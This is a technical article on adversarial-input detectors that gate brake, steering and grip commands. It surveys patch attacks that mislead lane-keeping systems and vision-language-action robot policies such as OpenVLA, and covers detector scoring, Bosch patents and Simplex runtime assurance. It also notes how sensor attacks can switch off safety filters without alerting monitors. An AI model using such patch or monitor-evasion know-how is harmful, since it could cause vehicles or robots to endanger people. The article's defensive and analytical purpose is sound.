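# Adversarial-input detectors as gates on actuator control signals

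## How a manipulated input becomes a wrong movement

An adversarial-input detector is a program that scores how likely it is that someone altered or built a neural network's input to cause a mistake. On a machine that moves, engineers can connect the detector to the controls so that a command to brake, steer or grip takes effect only if the input behind it passes the check. The detector, its cut-off score and the rule that decides which commands get through form a gate. When the gate withholds a command, a simpler or safer behaviour, called the fallback, has to take over. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool image-recognition networks. This weakness matters more now that such networks steer cars and move robot arms.

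### The control loop

A car with a lane-keeping system travels along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and a camera behind its windscreen takes 20 pictures a second. Each picture goes to the perception network, the neural network that turns sensor data into information the rest of the system can use, here the position and curve of the lane ahead. The controller, usually a conventional program, compares that lane with the car's course and calculates a steering angle. It sends the angle as a control signal to the actuator, the part that acts on the world, here the steering motor. The wheels turn, the car moves 1.25 metres, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place.

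The controller has no access to the image. If the perception network outputs a lane that bends left, the controller steers left, which is correct by its own rules. The basic loop doesn't test whether the image can be trusted, so a gate adds that test.

Many newer robots have a shorter chain. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the bottle into the pot") and puts out movements directly. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe the loop around such a network with two formulas. The network f maps the image xₜ at time t and the instruction l to an action:

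aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

The environment T then turns the present state of the robot and its surroundings, together with that action, into the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The camera records the next image from the new state, so an error changes the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a neural network get it wrong. In the classic version, the attacker changes every pixel of an image very slightly, with a limit on how much any one pixel can change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, a person will hardly notice the difference, yet the network's output can change completely. The attacker calculates which combination of small changes has this effect; random noise of the same strength usually has very little. The method is less practical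 against a moving car, because the attacker normally needs a way to alter the data between camera and network, frame after frame.

An adversarial patch needs no such access. It is a printed or pasted pattern, confined to part of the scene, that misleads the network when it is in view. The pattern may be as garish as the attacker likes, since the limit applies to its area and leaves the strength of the change free. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the patched image as

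x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ R(δ)

Here x is the original image, δ is the patch, and R(δ) is the patch as it appears in the frame after rotation and skew. The mask M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the image outside the patch is unchanged. But the attacker needs one fixed pattern that keeps working as the camera moves and the light changes.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) introduced a pattern that looks like a dirty repair patch on the asphalt and works against automated lane centring. It targets the shape of the driving path that the software computes just before the steering controller, so changing the path effectively changes the steering angle. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an experiment with cruder markings, in which a few small stickers on a road without the original lane line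 misled a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. The paper reports that drawn lines are less effective than the dirty patch, but it rates the weakness as more severe because anyone can easily add them.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel of a patch influences the output. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the network but can send it many inputs and study the outputs, or build the patch against a substitute network and rely on it also working against the target.

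A patch built on one model can also cause a large drop in another model's success. Lu and colleagues built a patch on one version of OpenVLA, a publicly available vision-language-action model, and tested it in simulation on a related model that they had not used in building it. The related model completed 98.25% of its tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it. It completed 40.25% with a second patch, built on a version trained on recordings of real robots. On four other related models, each tuned to a single family of tasks, average success fell from 97% to 43.5% with the first patch and to 61.5% with the second. Transfer is easier between these models because they all descend from OpenVLA. This condition is realistic, since when a manufacturer starts from a public model, anyone can use that model as a good substitute for the manufacturer's own when building a patch.

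### Patches that change what robots do

Wang and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real robot arm. A colour camera above the workspace supplied images to a seven-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA, and the patch, 18 centimetres square, stood on a rigid support facing the camera. The attacker's knowledge is between white-box and black-box. It can query the model and use some internal information, but it cannot alter the model or send commands to the arm. It must design the patch using only the opening frames of a run and cannot change it afterwards.

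The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. In simulation, with a patch built from the first 30 frames, between 72.8% and 90.7% of runs failed, depending on the family of tasks, including any runs that would have failed anyway. Standard image clean-up barely helped. The average failure rate was 81.0% with no defence, 79.2% after JPEG compression and 80.2% after blurring.

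Any large, colourful square in the workspace might confuse a robot, whether or not its pattern is adversarial. Wang and colleagues report no runs of the arm with an ordinary printed square, which would help separate the two effects. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control, in closed-loop simulation with 400 trials per condition. The patches were built with full access to FastWAM, a robot policy (a network that chooses a robot's actions) that also draws on predictions of how the scene will change. FastWAM's success rate was 95.5% with no patch, 62.25% with a random pattern and 32.5% to 35.25% with the two optimised patches, so more than half of the drop also occurred with the random pattern. On π0, a policy that was not used to build the patches, the success rate was 93% with no patch, 76.25% with the random pattern and 24.25% to 26% with the optimised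 patches. Most of the drop on π0 was therefore due to the design of the pattern.

These task success rates measure danger only roughly, because they count a run as a failure whether the robot leaves a bottle standing on the table or swings its arm into something. They do show that static printed material can change a robot's actions through its camera alone.

### Why an error in a loop differs from a wrong label

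Errors can accumulate in the lane-keeping car, unlike in a network that labels photographs, because each wrong output moves the car and the next output starts from the new position. Suppose a patch makes the perception network output a lane angled one degree to the left of the real one, and the car follows it. At 25 metres per second, the car drifts sideways at about 0.44 metres per second, or 2 centimetres per frame. After a single wrong frame, the next correct one lets the controller steer back without passengers noticing. After 40 wrong frames, or two seconds, the car has drifted 0.87 metres. That puts a 1.8-metre-wide car that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane just over the line, because it had only 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

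Simulations of real driving software show drifts of similar size. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), the driver-assistance system OpenPilot drove at 20 metres per second towards dirty road patches of several designs. Its largest sideways deviation was between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, enough to take the car out of its lane.

Feedback also gives the machine some protection by correcting small or brief errors. When Wang and colleagues tested an older patch design for comparison, the robot strayed for a moment and then typically recovered. Their own patch was weaker on tasks with short, tightly constrained motions, where the arm could correct small deviations before the end. When they built the patch from only ten frames, 33.4% of those runs failed, compared with 83.2% in a family of tasks that varies the objects. An attacker therefore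 gains little from one bad frame and looks for an error that persists or keeps pushing the machine in one direction. A patch on the road can produce such an error without further effort because it stays in view as the car approaches. The harm can continue after the patch is out of view if the car is already pointing the wrong way.

In some robots, one manipulated input can affect many movements. FastWAM, for example, computes 32 control actions at a time from one pair of camera images. When the failure happens also depends on how far the robot has got in its task. Liu and colleagues used tasks with two objects and placed the patch under the second. In 253 of the 290 failed runs with one of their patches, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. Although the patch was on the table from the start, most failures came when the robot turned to the object on top of it.

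### Scores, thresholds and the two rates

A detector scores each input for how likely it is to be adversarial and rejects the input if the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects at a given threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it rejects. The counts below are for a hypothetical test of the lane-keeping car on 10,200 camera frames.

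| Frames in the test | Total | Rejected | Let through | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | False alarm rate: 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Adversarial | 200 | 180 | 20 | Detection rate: 180 / 200 = 90% |

Lowering the threshold can raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and never lowers either. In this example, a lower threshold might catch 190 of the 200 adversarial frames (95%) but also reject 400 harmless ones (4%). The designer sets the threshold to choose between such pairs of rates, and a better detector catches more adversarial frames at the same false-alarm rate.

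Both rates here are per frame, but some studies count whole runs, and the two measures can differ widely for the same detector. In a control loop, the effect of missed frames also depends on their timing, which the table does not show. If the 20 missed frames are scattered over several minutes, the car will probably correct each error, but 20 in a row leave it under the attacker's influence for a second, or 25 metres of road. A detection rate also holds only for the attacks tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and builds inputs to fool it and the perception network at the same time, may lower the rate considerably.

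### What EU law asks

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Article 15(5) requires makers of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these and other attacks. A detector is one way to meet part of that requirement, but the article does not set a detection rate or require a gate. Article 15(4) adds that robustness may come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and a fallback after a rejected input fits that description.

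None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before their original start date of 2 August 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

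Even the later date is only indirectly relevant to the lane-keeping car and the factory robot. Motor vehicles are in Section B of the amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery there too. Article 15 does not bind Section B products directly, so comparable duties have to come through each sector's rules. For machinery, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lifts and medical devices remain in Section A, where Article 15 itself will apply to high-risk systems. The technical standards that would spell out these duties are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

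## Where the detector sits between the network and the actuator

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) found that most research on monitors for perception networks stops at raising an alert. A gate also needs a rule that turns the alert into a different control signal. The Robert Bosch GmbH patent *Method and Device for Improving the Robustness with Respect to “Adversarial Examples”* (Mummadi, Metzen and Fischer, 2020; US 10,824,122) describes the whole path from sensor to actuator.

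### The Bosch gate

In the Bosch design, the same image goes to two neural networks. The perception network gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "river". The detector puts out a number between 0 and 1, the probability that someone has manipulated the image so that those labels are wrong. Both results go to an output unit, which compares the probability with a threshold and forms the control signal:

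```
for each new image x:
    labels  = perception_network(x)
    p_manip = detector(x)              # between 0 and 1

    if p_manip < threshold:
        A = control_signal(labels)     # normal operation
    else:
        A = safe_mode_signal()

    send A to the actuator
```

The detector's output only determines whether the output unit uses the labels; it does not change them. Bosch's engineers train the detector on untouched and manipulated images while keeping the perception network fixed. In a later Bosch patent, *Method and Apparatus for Improving the Robustness of a Machine Learning System* (2023), they first harden the perception network against attacks and then train the detector on new attacks against the hardened version.

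The sensor can be a camera, radar, ultrasound or a satellite positioning receiver, and the actuator can be a partly autonomous car, a production robot or a lock. For a lock, a camera looks for a face, and the control signal makes an access system grant or refuse entry to a physical place or a computer system.

The lane-keeping car can recover from one wrong frame, but a lock has already failed if the detector misses a single adversarial image and the door opens for an intruder. The lock does have an easy fallback, because it can refuse entry and let the person try again. A car at motorway speed has no equally harmless option.

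This patent gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or running time, and the grant of the patent does not show that the gate works well or that anyone has built it. The threshold gate appears only in the description. The legal claims cover methods of making manipulated inputs, testing a network with them and training a detector.

### Attacking the current image as a test

The patent also describes a check that works without the detector. While the machine is running, the system builds an adversarial example from the image that has just arrived and calculates how the machine would have responded to it. The steps are:

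1. The system computes the labels for the image x and, from them, the control signal A.
2. It chooses a set of false labels as a target. To simulate an attack that hides pedestrians, for instance, it gives each "pedestrian" pixel the label of the nearest pixel that is not a pedestrian, and leaves all other labels unchanged.
3. It changes the image in small steps that bring the network's output closer to the target, with a limit on the total change. It might stop after ten steps.
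4. It feeds the changed image to the same perception network and computes another control signal, A_adv.
5. It compares the two signals. If |A − A_adv| is greater than a limit L, the system counts as not robust and goes into safe mode.

Suppose a car is braking at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian. With the changed image, the pedestrian disappears from the labels and the braking command drops to zero. If L is 2 m/s², the difference of 6 m/s² exceeds it and the car goes into safe mode, although nobody has attacked it.

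The check therefore measures whether a small change to this image could alter the movement, whereas a detector estimates whether someone has already changed the image. A harmless image fails the check if the network is fragile there, and an adversarial image can pass. If an attacker has already hidden the pedestrian, the network's output contains no pedestrian pixels to erase, so the target in step 2 is the same as the current output. It follows from the recipe that A_adv should be close to A, and the car drives on. This makes the check a poor substitute for a detector against the attack it simulates.

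Researchers use similar disturbances to detect attacks. Ferreira and colleagues describe methods that compress the image or randomly change the network, then check whether the output changes. These methods rest on the assumption that the output for a valid image withstands small disturbances, so an unstable output counts as a sign of manipulation. Bosch's disturbance is harsher because the system calculates it to do damage. A network without special hardening could fail that test on a large share of ordinary images, and the machine would then spend much of its time in safe mode.

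The calculation is also slow, because each of the ten steps runs the perception network forwards and then backwards to find out how each pixel affects the output. In a related Bosch patent, *Method and Device for Improving the Robustness Against "Adversarial Examples"*, Mummadi, Metzen and Fischer (2021) calculate one disturbance in advance from a set of training images, store it and add it to each new image. This takes only one addition and one extra run of the network per image. The disturbance can be a small tile repeated across the whole picture, which keeps it from fitting the training images too closely. The test is probably weaker, because the disturbance is not tailored to each image.

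### A safe mode that caps the command

When the check fails, the machine doesn't have to stop. In one version of the safe mode, the system keeps the control signal but holds its absolute size below what the patent calls a criticality limit. The parent patent, *Method and device for improving the robustness with respect to “adversarial examples”* (2019), claims this restriction of the control signal along with the comparison of the two signals. With a cap C, a simple way to do it is

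A_safe = max(−C, min(C, A))

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this operation hard clamping. Control engineers ordinarily use it to keep commands within an actuator's physical range. If the limit C is 2 degrees of steering, a command of 15 degrees becomes 2, and a command of −1 degree is unchanged.

The cap prevents a violent swerve but does little against a small, persistent error. The one-degree error that took the lane-keeping car over the line would hardly require a steering command near the cap. Capping the brake can even do harm, because it would turn an emergency stop into gentle braking. A false alarm could then cause the collision that the network had correctly tried to avoid. A designer would have to cap acceleration but not braking, and make a similar decision for every other actuator.

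### Before, beside, inside or after the network

Bosch puts the detector beside the perception network. The table compares this with three other positions.

| Position of the detector | What it can see | Cost in time | Failures it shares with the perception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network | The raw sensor data | Its whole running time, if the network waits for the result | Anything the sensor misses or distorts |
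| Beside the network | The same raw data | None, if it has its own processor and finishes first | The same sensor faults, and often similar weaknesses if both are neural networks |
| On the inner activations | The numbers that the network's hidden layers compute | Little for one layer, more for several; it has to wait for those layers | Anything the network has already lost or misread by that layer |
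| On the final command | The control signal, and earlier ones if it stores them | Very little | Every perception error that leads to a plausible command |

Placing the detector before the network or beside it mainly affects timing. If the perception network needs 30 milliseconds per image and the detector needs 20, running them in sequence takes 50 milliseconds, which is all the time between two frames at 20 frames a second. Running them in parallel takes 30 milliseconds, provided that each has its own processor. The one advantage of placing the detector first is that the system can reject a bad image without spending any time labeling it.

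In either position, the detector can be simple. Some detectors compare the noise and lighting of each image with normal values, an approach engineers have used to find water drops in driving images. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from normal images, a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests an unusual input. According to Ferreira and colleagues, conventional image processing is good at finding faulty sensors and changes in weather or light but misses subtler changes.

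A detector that reads only the image is independent of the perception network, so a separate team can develop it without access to the network's weights. But the detector also has no direct information about which images that network gets wrong. Two networks trained on the same pictures can learn different features, so an image that an autoencoder classifies as normal may still cause the perception network to make an error. Bosch's method reduces this problem by training the detector on attacks built against the network it protects.

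The activations give more direct evidence of how the network has processed an image. A detector in this position compares them with the activations that the training images produced. They can be too much data for a small on-board computer, so some designs record only whether each neuron was active. Choosing the layer is also hard. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer and method varied between datasets, with no agreed rule for choosing them. The manufacturer also needs access to the network's internals and will probably have to adjust the detector each time it retrains the network.

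Checking the perception network's labels before they reach the controller takes less computing than most of these methods. One such monitor looks for flicker, where an object appears and disappears across successive video frames. It could catch an attack that works only some of the time, but it would miss a patch that hides an object in every frame, because that produces no flicker.

Most of the evidence of an adversarial input is lost once the perception result has become a command. A steering angle of three degrees is correct on some roads and wrong on others, and the angle alone does not show which road the car is on. With a vision-language-action model, the designer has fewer places to put the detector because there are no intermediate labels to check.

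The published evidence does not let us rank these positions by detection rate. Ferreira and colleagues describe conflicting results and differing test methods, and they cite an earlier evaluation in which several detectors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

A check on the final command becomes much more useful if it also takes account of where the machine is and how fast it is moving. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It needed no information about the pilot's condition. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor replaces or changes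 a command that would make the machine unsafe. They describe the monitor as a function R of the machine's state x and the desired command:

u_act = R(x, u_des)

The state includes quantities such as position and speed. The actual command u_act should stay as close to the desired one as safety allows. The method is the same whether the desired command comes from a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

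The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't be saved by any controller. A state is safe only if the machine can still avoid harm from there. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25² / (2 × 8), or about 39 metres, to stop, so the monitor must start the braking before an obstacle in the car's path is closer than that, with some margin for delay.

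Simplex is a widely used form of runtime assurance. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simpler baseline controller when necessary. In the version that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, and the advanced controller can remain uncertified. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The decision module in that work calculates every position the car could reach in the near future. It switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

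Later designs relax parts of this scheme. In the traditional version, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller and to retrain it after its mistakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks while the machine runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

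### What each method misses

Simplex can catch dangerous commands whatever their cause, including fog, a software bug or an adversarial example that the detector missed. It also doesn't react to an attack that has no dangerous effect, whereas a detector gate might stop the machine unnecessarily.

A gate can catch wrong actions that break no safety limit. If a patch makes a robot arm put a bottle beside the pot, the arm may never come near a person or a forbidden area, so a Simplex monitor would not intervene. Nor would it stop a lock from opening for the wrong face. A gate can also react to the first suspicious frame, while a car is still in the middle of its lane, whereas a Simplex monitor intervenes only when the car approaches the edge of the safe states.

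A more serious weakness of Simplex is that its monitor needs the true state. If the monitor gets the car's lane position from the perception network, a patch that corrupts the network's estimate can let the car drift towards the line while the monitor's figures show it in the centre. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which a sensor attack could switch off such a safety filter without triggering an anomaly detector, so a single attack can defeat even a combination of the two methods.

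*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) tested this weakness in simulation. A vehicle moved within a 10-by-10-metre area and used a neural network to estimate its state from its distances to four landmarks. The attacker changed the distance measurements slightly to push the vehicle outwards. A standard safety filter, which treats the estimated state as correct, did not keep the vehicle inside. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all the runs shown, 20 for each of two arrangements of the landmarks.

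GUARDIAN assumes that the attacker can change each measurement by at most ε. From that limit, a verification program calculates a set X̄ that is certain to contain the true state. The filter lets a command u through only if

min V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0, over all states s in X̄ and all disturbances d

Here f gives the next state, d stands for effects such as wind, and V is zero or more in every state from which the machine can still stay safe. The command must therefore be safe for the worst state that fits the measurements. If it isn't, the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome. The filter uses no detector and doesn't need to establish whether an attack is under way.

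In another simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway at 5 metres per second using camera images of only 8 by 16 pixels. An attack on the images drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but GUARDIAN kept it on, using about 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second control step for its calculation. The guarantee depends on the limit ε, which suits small changes spread across an image. A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so an ε large enough to allow for it would probably make X̄ too wide to be useful. The method also requires a calculation beforehand that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

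Without such a limit on the attack, the Simplex guarantee is in doubt. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned control in mobile phone networks, notes that existing guarantees assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. Engineers can calculate how much random errors at a known rate raise the probability of failure. But an attacker who controls the measurements can choose the errors, which may make it impossible to determine whether the condition for switching has been met.

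Another way out is to give the monitor a different source of information. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a conventional geometric program beside the neural network. The program only has to find out whether something is in the way, not what it is. Because it follows fixed rules, engineers can work out in advance which obstacles it will detect. In a simplified example, it detects every obstacle of height y at distance x if

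y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the scanner. For the lowest obstacle that matters, this gives a detection distance of (y − b)/a, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within it. The program took 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of a small on-board computer. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the program finds, and a collision is possible, the safety layer takes corrective action.

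Bansal and colleagues tested the response in simulation by removing obstacles from the network's output, but did not specify what might cause such a fault. An adversarial patch that hides a lorry would have the same effect on the output, and the geometric program would not read the camera image containing the patch. This protects only against missed obstacles. If a patch makes the lane seem to bend and the road beside it is empty, the scanner detects no obstacle and the car can still leave its lane.

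## How the detector scores an input

The detector must reduce a camera image's many pixel values to a single score that the gate can compare with its threshold. Researchers calculate this score by training a network to recognise known attacks, testing how stable the perception network's output is, measuring how far the input lies from the training data, or comparing the perception network's output with a second network's. None of these scores directly measures whether someone has tampered with the input.

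### Adversarial and unusual inputs

An input is unusual if it differs from the network's training data. This can happen when nobody is attacking the car, as with snow on the lens or an overturned lorry across the motorway. An adversarial input, such as a photograph with a small, calculated change in every pixel, may resemble the training photographs so closely that a score for unusual inputs stays low.

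Each detector measures a property that tends to accompany attacks, because no program can read an attacker's intention from pixels. Harmless inputs sometimes share that property and cause false alarms. For the controller, only the correctness of the perception network's output matters. If the network detects an overturned lorry, a gate that rejects the image because such lorries are rare interferes with a correct braking command. But the gate should reject an ordinary image that the network misreads, even if no attacker is involved.

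To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable as a gate. Suppose 5% of harmless inputs score higher than every adversarial input and the rest score lower. The AUC is then 95%, but any threshold low enough to catch even one adversarial input also rejects at least 5% of the harmless ones.

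The figures also depend on the attacker, and researchers usually begin with attacks aimed only at the perception network.

### A small network trained on inner activations

One early method uses the activations of the network's hidden layers. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) connected a small detector network to one layer of an image classifier. The detector's output, p_adv, estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. Metzen and Fischer, two of the inventors of the Bosch gate, worked on this detector, and its training follows the same pattern, with a fixed classifier. The training set pairs every ordinary image with an adversarial version of it.

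Training minimises a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log(p_adv) for an adversarial image and −log(1 − p_adv) for an untouched one. If p_adv is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for an adversarial image and 2.30 for an untouched one, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The classifier labelled 91.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues attacked it with three methods. The fast method changes the image in one step, and the iterative method does so in ten smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between two labels and pushes the image across it. People could not see the changes.

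On a test set with equal numbers of untouched and adversarial images, the detector correctly identified more than 80% of images for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. The changes were invisible to people, but a gate would still need higher accuracy. A detector that is 90% accurate on both kinds of image rejects one untouched image in ten, which means two a second in the lane-keeping car.

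Metzen and colleagues repeated the test with a different classifier on larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except a mild version of the iterative method, where it did no better than chance. Its training had apparently stalled, because a detector trained on a stronger version of the attack found traces of the mild version with 78% accuracy.

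Accuracy also depends on which attacks the designers use to train the detector. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast method was 89% accurate against that method but only 61% accurate against one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool was between 81% and 91% accurate against all five attacks in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best layer for the detector was a middle one for the fast and iterative methods and a later one for DeepFool.

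This score measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of known attacks, not whether the image is unusual. Snow on the lens could score high or low, because neither half of the training set contained anything like it.

The Bosch patent *Method and Apparatus for Improving the Robustness of a Machine Learning System*, first filed in October 2017, describes hardening the perception network by training it to give the same output for the original and manipulated versions of a training signal. Hardening changes which alterations mislead the network, so the detector then needs to be trained on a new set of attacks. A detector trained on the old set would learn to recognise many attacks that no longer work. Ideally, the new set would contain only attacks that still succeed, since there is little reason for a gate to reject an image that does not mislead the network. The patent's abstract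 does not require this.

Any change to the perception network requires retraining the detector. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to avoid some of this retraining. They condense the activations from several stages of the old network into short lists of numbers and train a detector on the relationships between those lists. When a new network replaces the old one, they keep this part of the detector and train only an adapter that converts the new activations into a form it can use. The adapter still needs labelled images, and when these were very scarce, a new detector trained from scratch was competitive.

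### Compressing the image and comparing the outputs

A detector can score an input without training on attacks by measuring how much the network's output changes when the input is altered. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) alters images with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Small adversarial disturbances often depend on this detail, so compression tends to change the network's output more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one.

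VisionGuard first runs the classifier on the image x and obtains g(x), the probabilities of all the labels. It compresses the image lightly, at a JPEG quality of 92%, and runs the classifier again on the result, x′. The score is

J(x, x′) = min[ D(g(x), g(x′)), D(g(x′), g(x)) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

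The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical. Its value generally depends on the order in which the sets are compared, so VisionGuard calculates it in both orders and takes the smaller value.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "stop sign" and "speed limit". For an ordinary picture of a stop sign, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05 before compression and 0.94 and 0.06 after it, so J is about 0.001. For a picture that an attacker has altered, the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.90 before compression and 0.60 and 0.40 after it, so J is about 0.55. Any threshold between those two values of J rejects only the altered picture.

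Computing the score requires no examples of attacks, but setting the threshold does. Kantaros and colleagues measure the detection rate and false alarm rate on test images at many thresholds, then choose the threshold that comes closest to detecting every attack with no false alarms. This rule gives the two rates equal weight, although harmless frames vastly outnumber adversarial ones on a real road.

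The detector was tested on three image datasets, using attacks that did not take the detector into account. The AUC range covers the different attacks and attack strengths.

| Test images | AUC | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 57.1% to 96.3% | 1.6 ms |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 76.9% to 94.2% | 18.7 ms |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 85.6% to 99.8% | 80 ms |

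On ImageNet, compression at 92% quality generally worked better than heavier or lighter compression. The AUC ranged from 80.9% to 94.3% at 75% quality and from 82.2% to 93.4% at 98% quality. Processing an ImageNet picture already takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames of the lane-keeping car.

These figures are harder to interpret because Kantaros and colleagues count an untouched image as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it. The ImageNet classifier was right 73.4% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the untouched images went into the adversarial group. The harmless group contained only correctly classified images, on which the classifier's outputs are probably more stable than average. If so, the false alarm rate on all untouched images would be higher than the curves indicate. This counting rule matters less for a gate than for a study of attacks, because rejecting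 a misclassified image is useful whatever caused the error.

Kantaros and colleagues also tested how VisionGuard scores images that are unusual but not adversarial. They added random noise to ordinary images and compared the scores of clean and noisy images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The AUC was between 44.6% and 55.4%, so the noise hardly changed the score. Random noise makes an image unusual without making the classifier's output unstable, and VisionGuard measures only instability. However, the noise was mild and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 1% on average.

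VisionGuard is not designed to detect patches. Light compression is unlikely to disturb a printed patch much, and JPEG compression barely helped in the robot simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues. If the network gives much the same wrong output before and after compression, J stays low and the gate lets the command through.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

A detector can also look for unusual inputs directly. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) describe a density score that does this, along with scores based on the network's confidence. The density score adds up how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label, so a low score suggests an unusual image. In their experiments on robots that label every pixel of a scene, an attack at its strongest lowered mean IoU, a measure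 of agreement between labelled regions, from 1.00 to 0.10. They report no detection rate or false alarm rate for the scores.

Kantaros and colleagues tested a density detector on two image datasets. Its AUC was between 80.8% and 96.9% on CIFAR-10, but fell to between 43.2% and 54.9% on ImageNet, about the level of chance. Success on small images is evidently a poor predictor of performance on larger ones. Extracting the activations of 1.2 million training images took about 36 hours.

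Many control systems need a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, rather than a label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector for this case. The detector uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a range of plausible codes, so it can rebuild the image several times with small differences.

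In this version, each code also depends on the distance the network has estimated. Suppose a stationary car is 15 metres ahead and an attack makes the network estimate 80 metres. The codes then come from the region for 80 metres, and the rebuilt picture shows a small, distant car. The large difference between this picture and the camera image reveals that the estimate is wrong.

The calculation runs as follows:

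1. Before the system goes into use, the engineers keep some training images aside as a calibration set. For each of these, they calculate the rebuilding error α = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂.
2. For each new camera image, the detector makes N rebuilt versions and calculates the error of each.
3. It turns each error into a p-value, the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. If 20 of 1,000 calibration images have such an error, p is 0.02.
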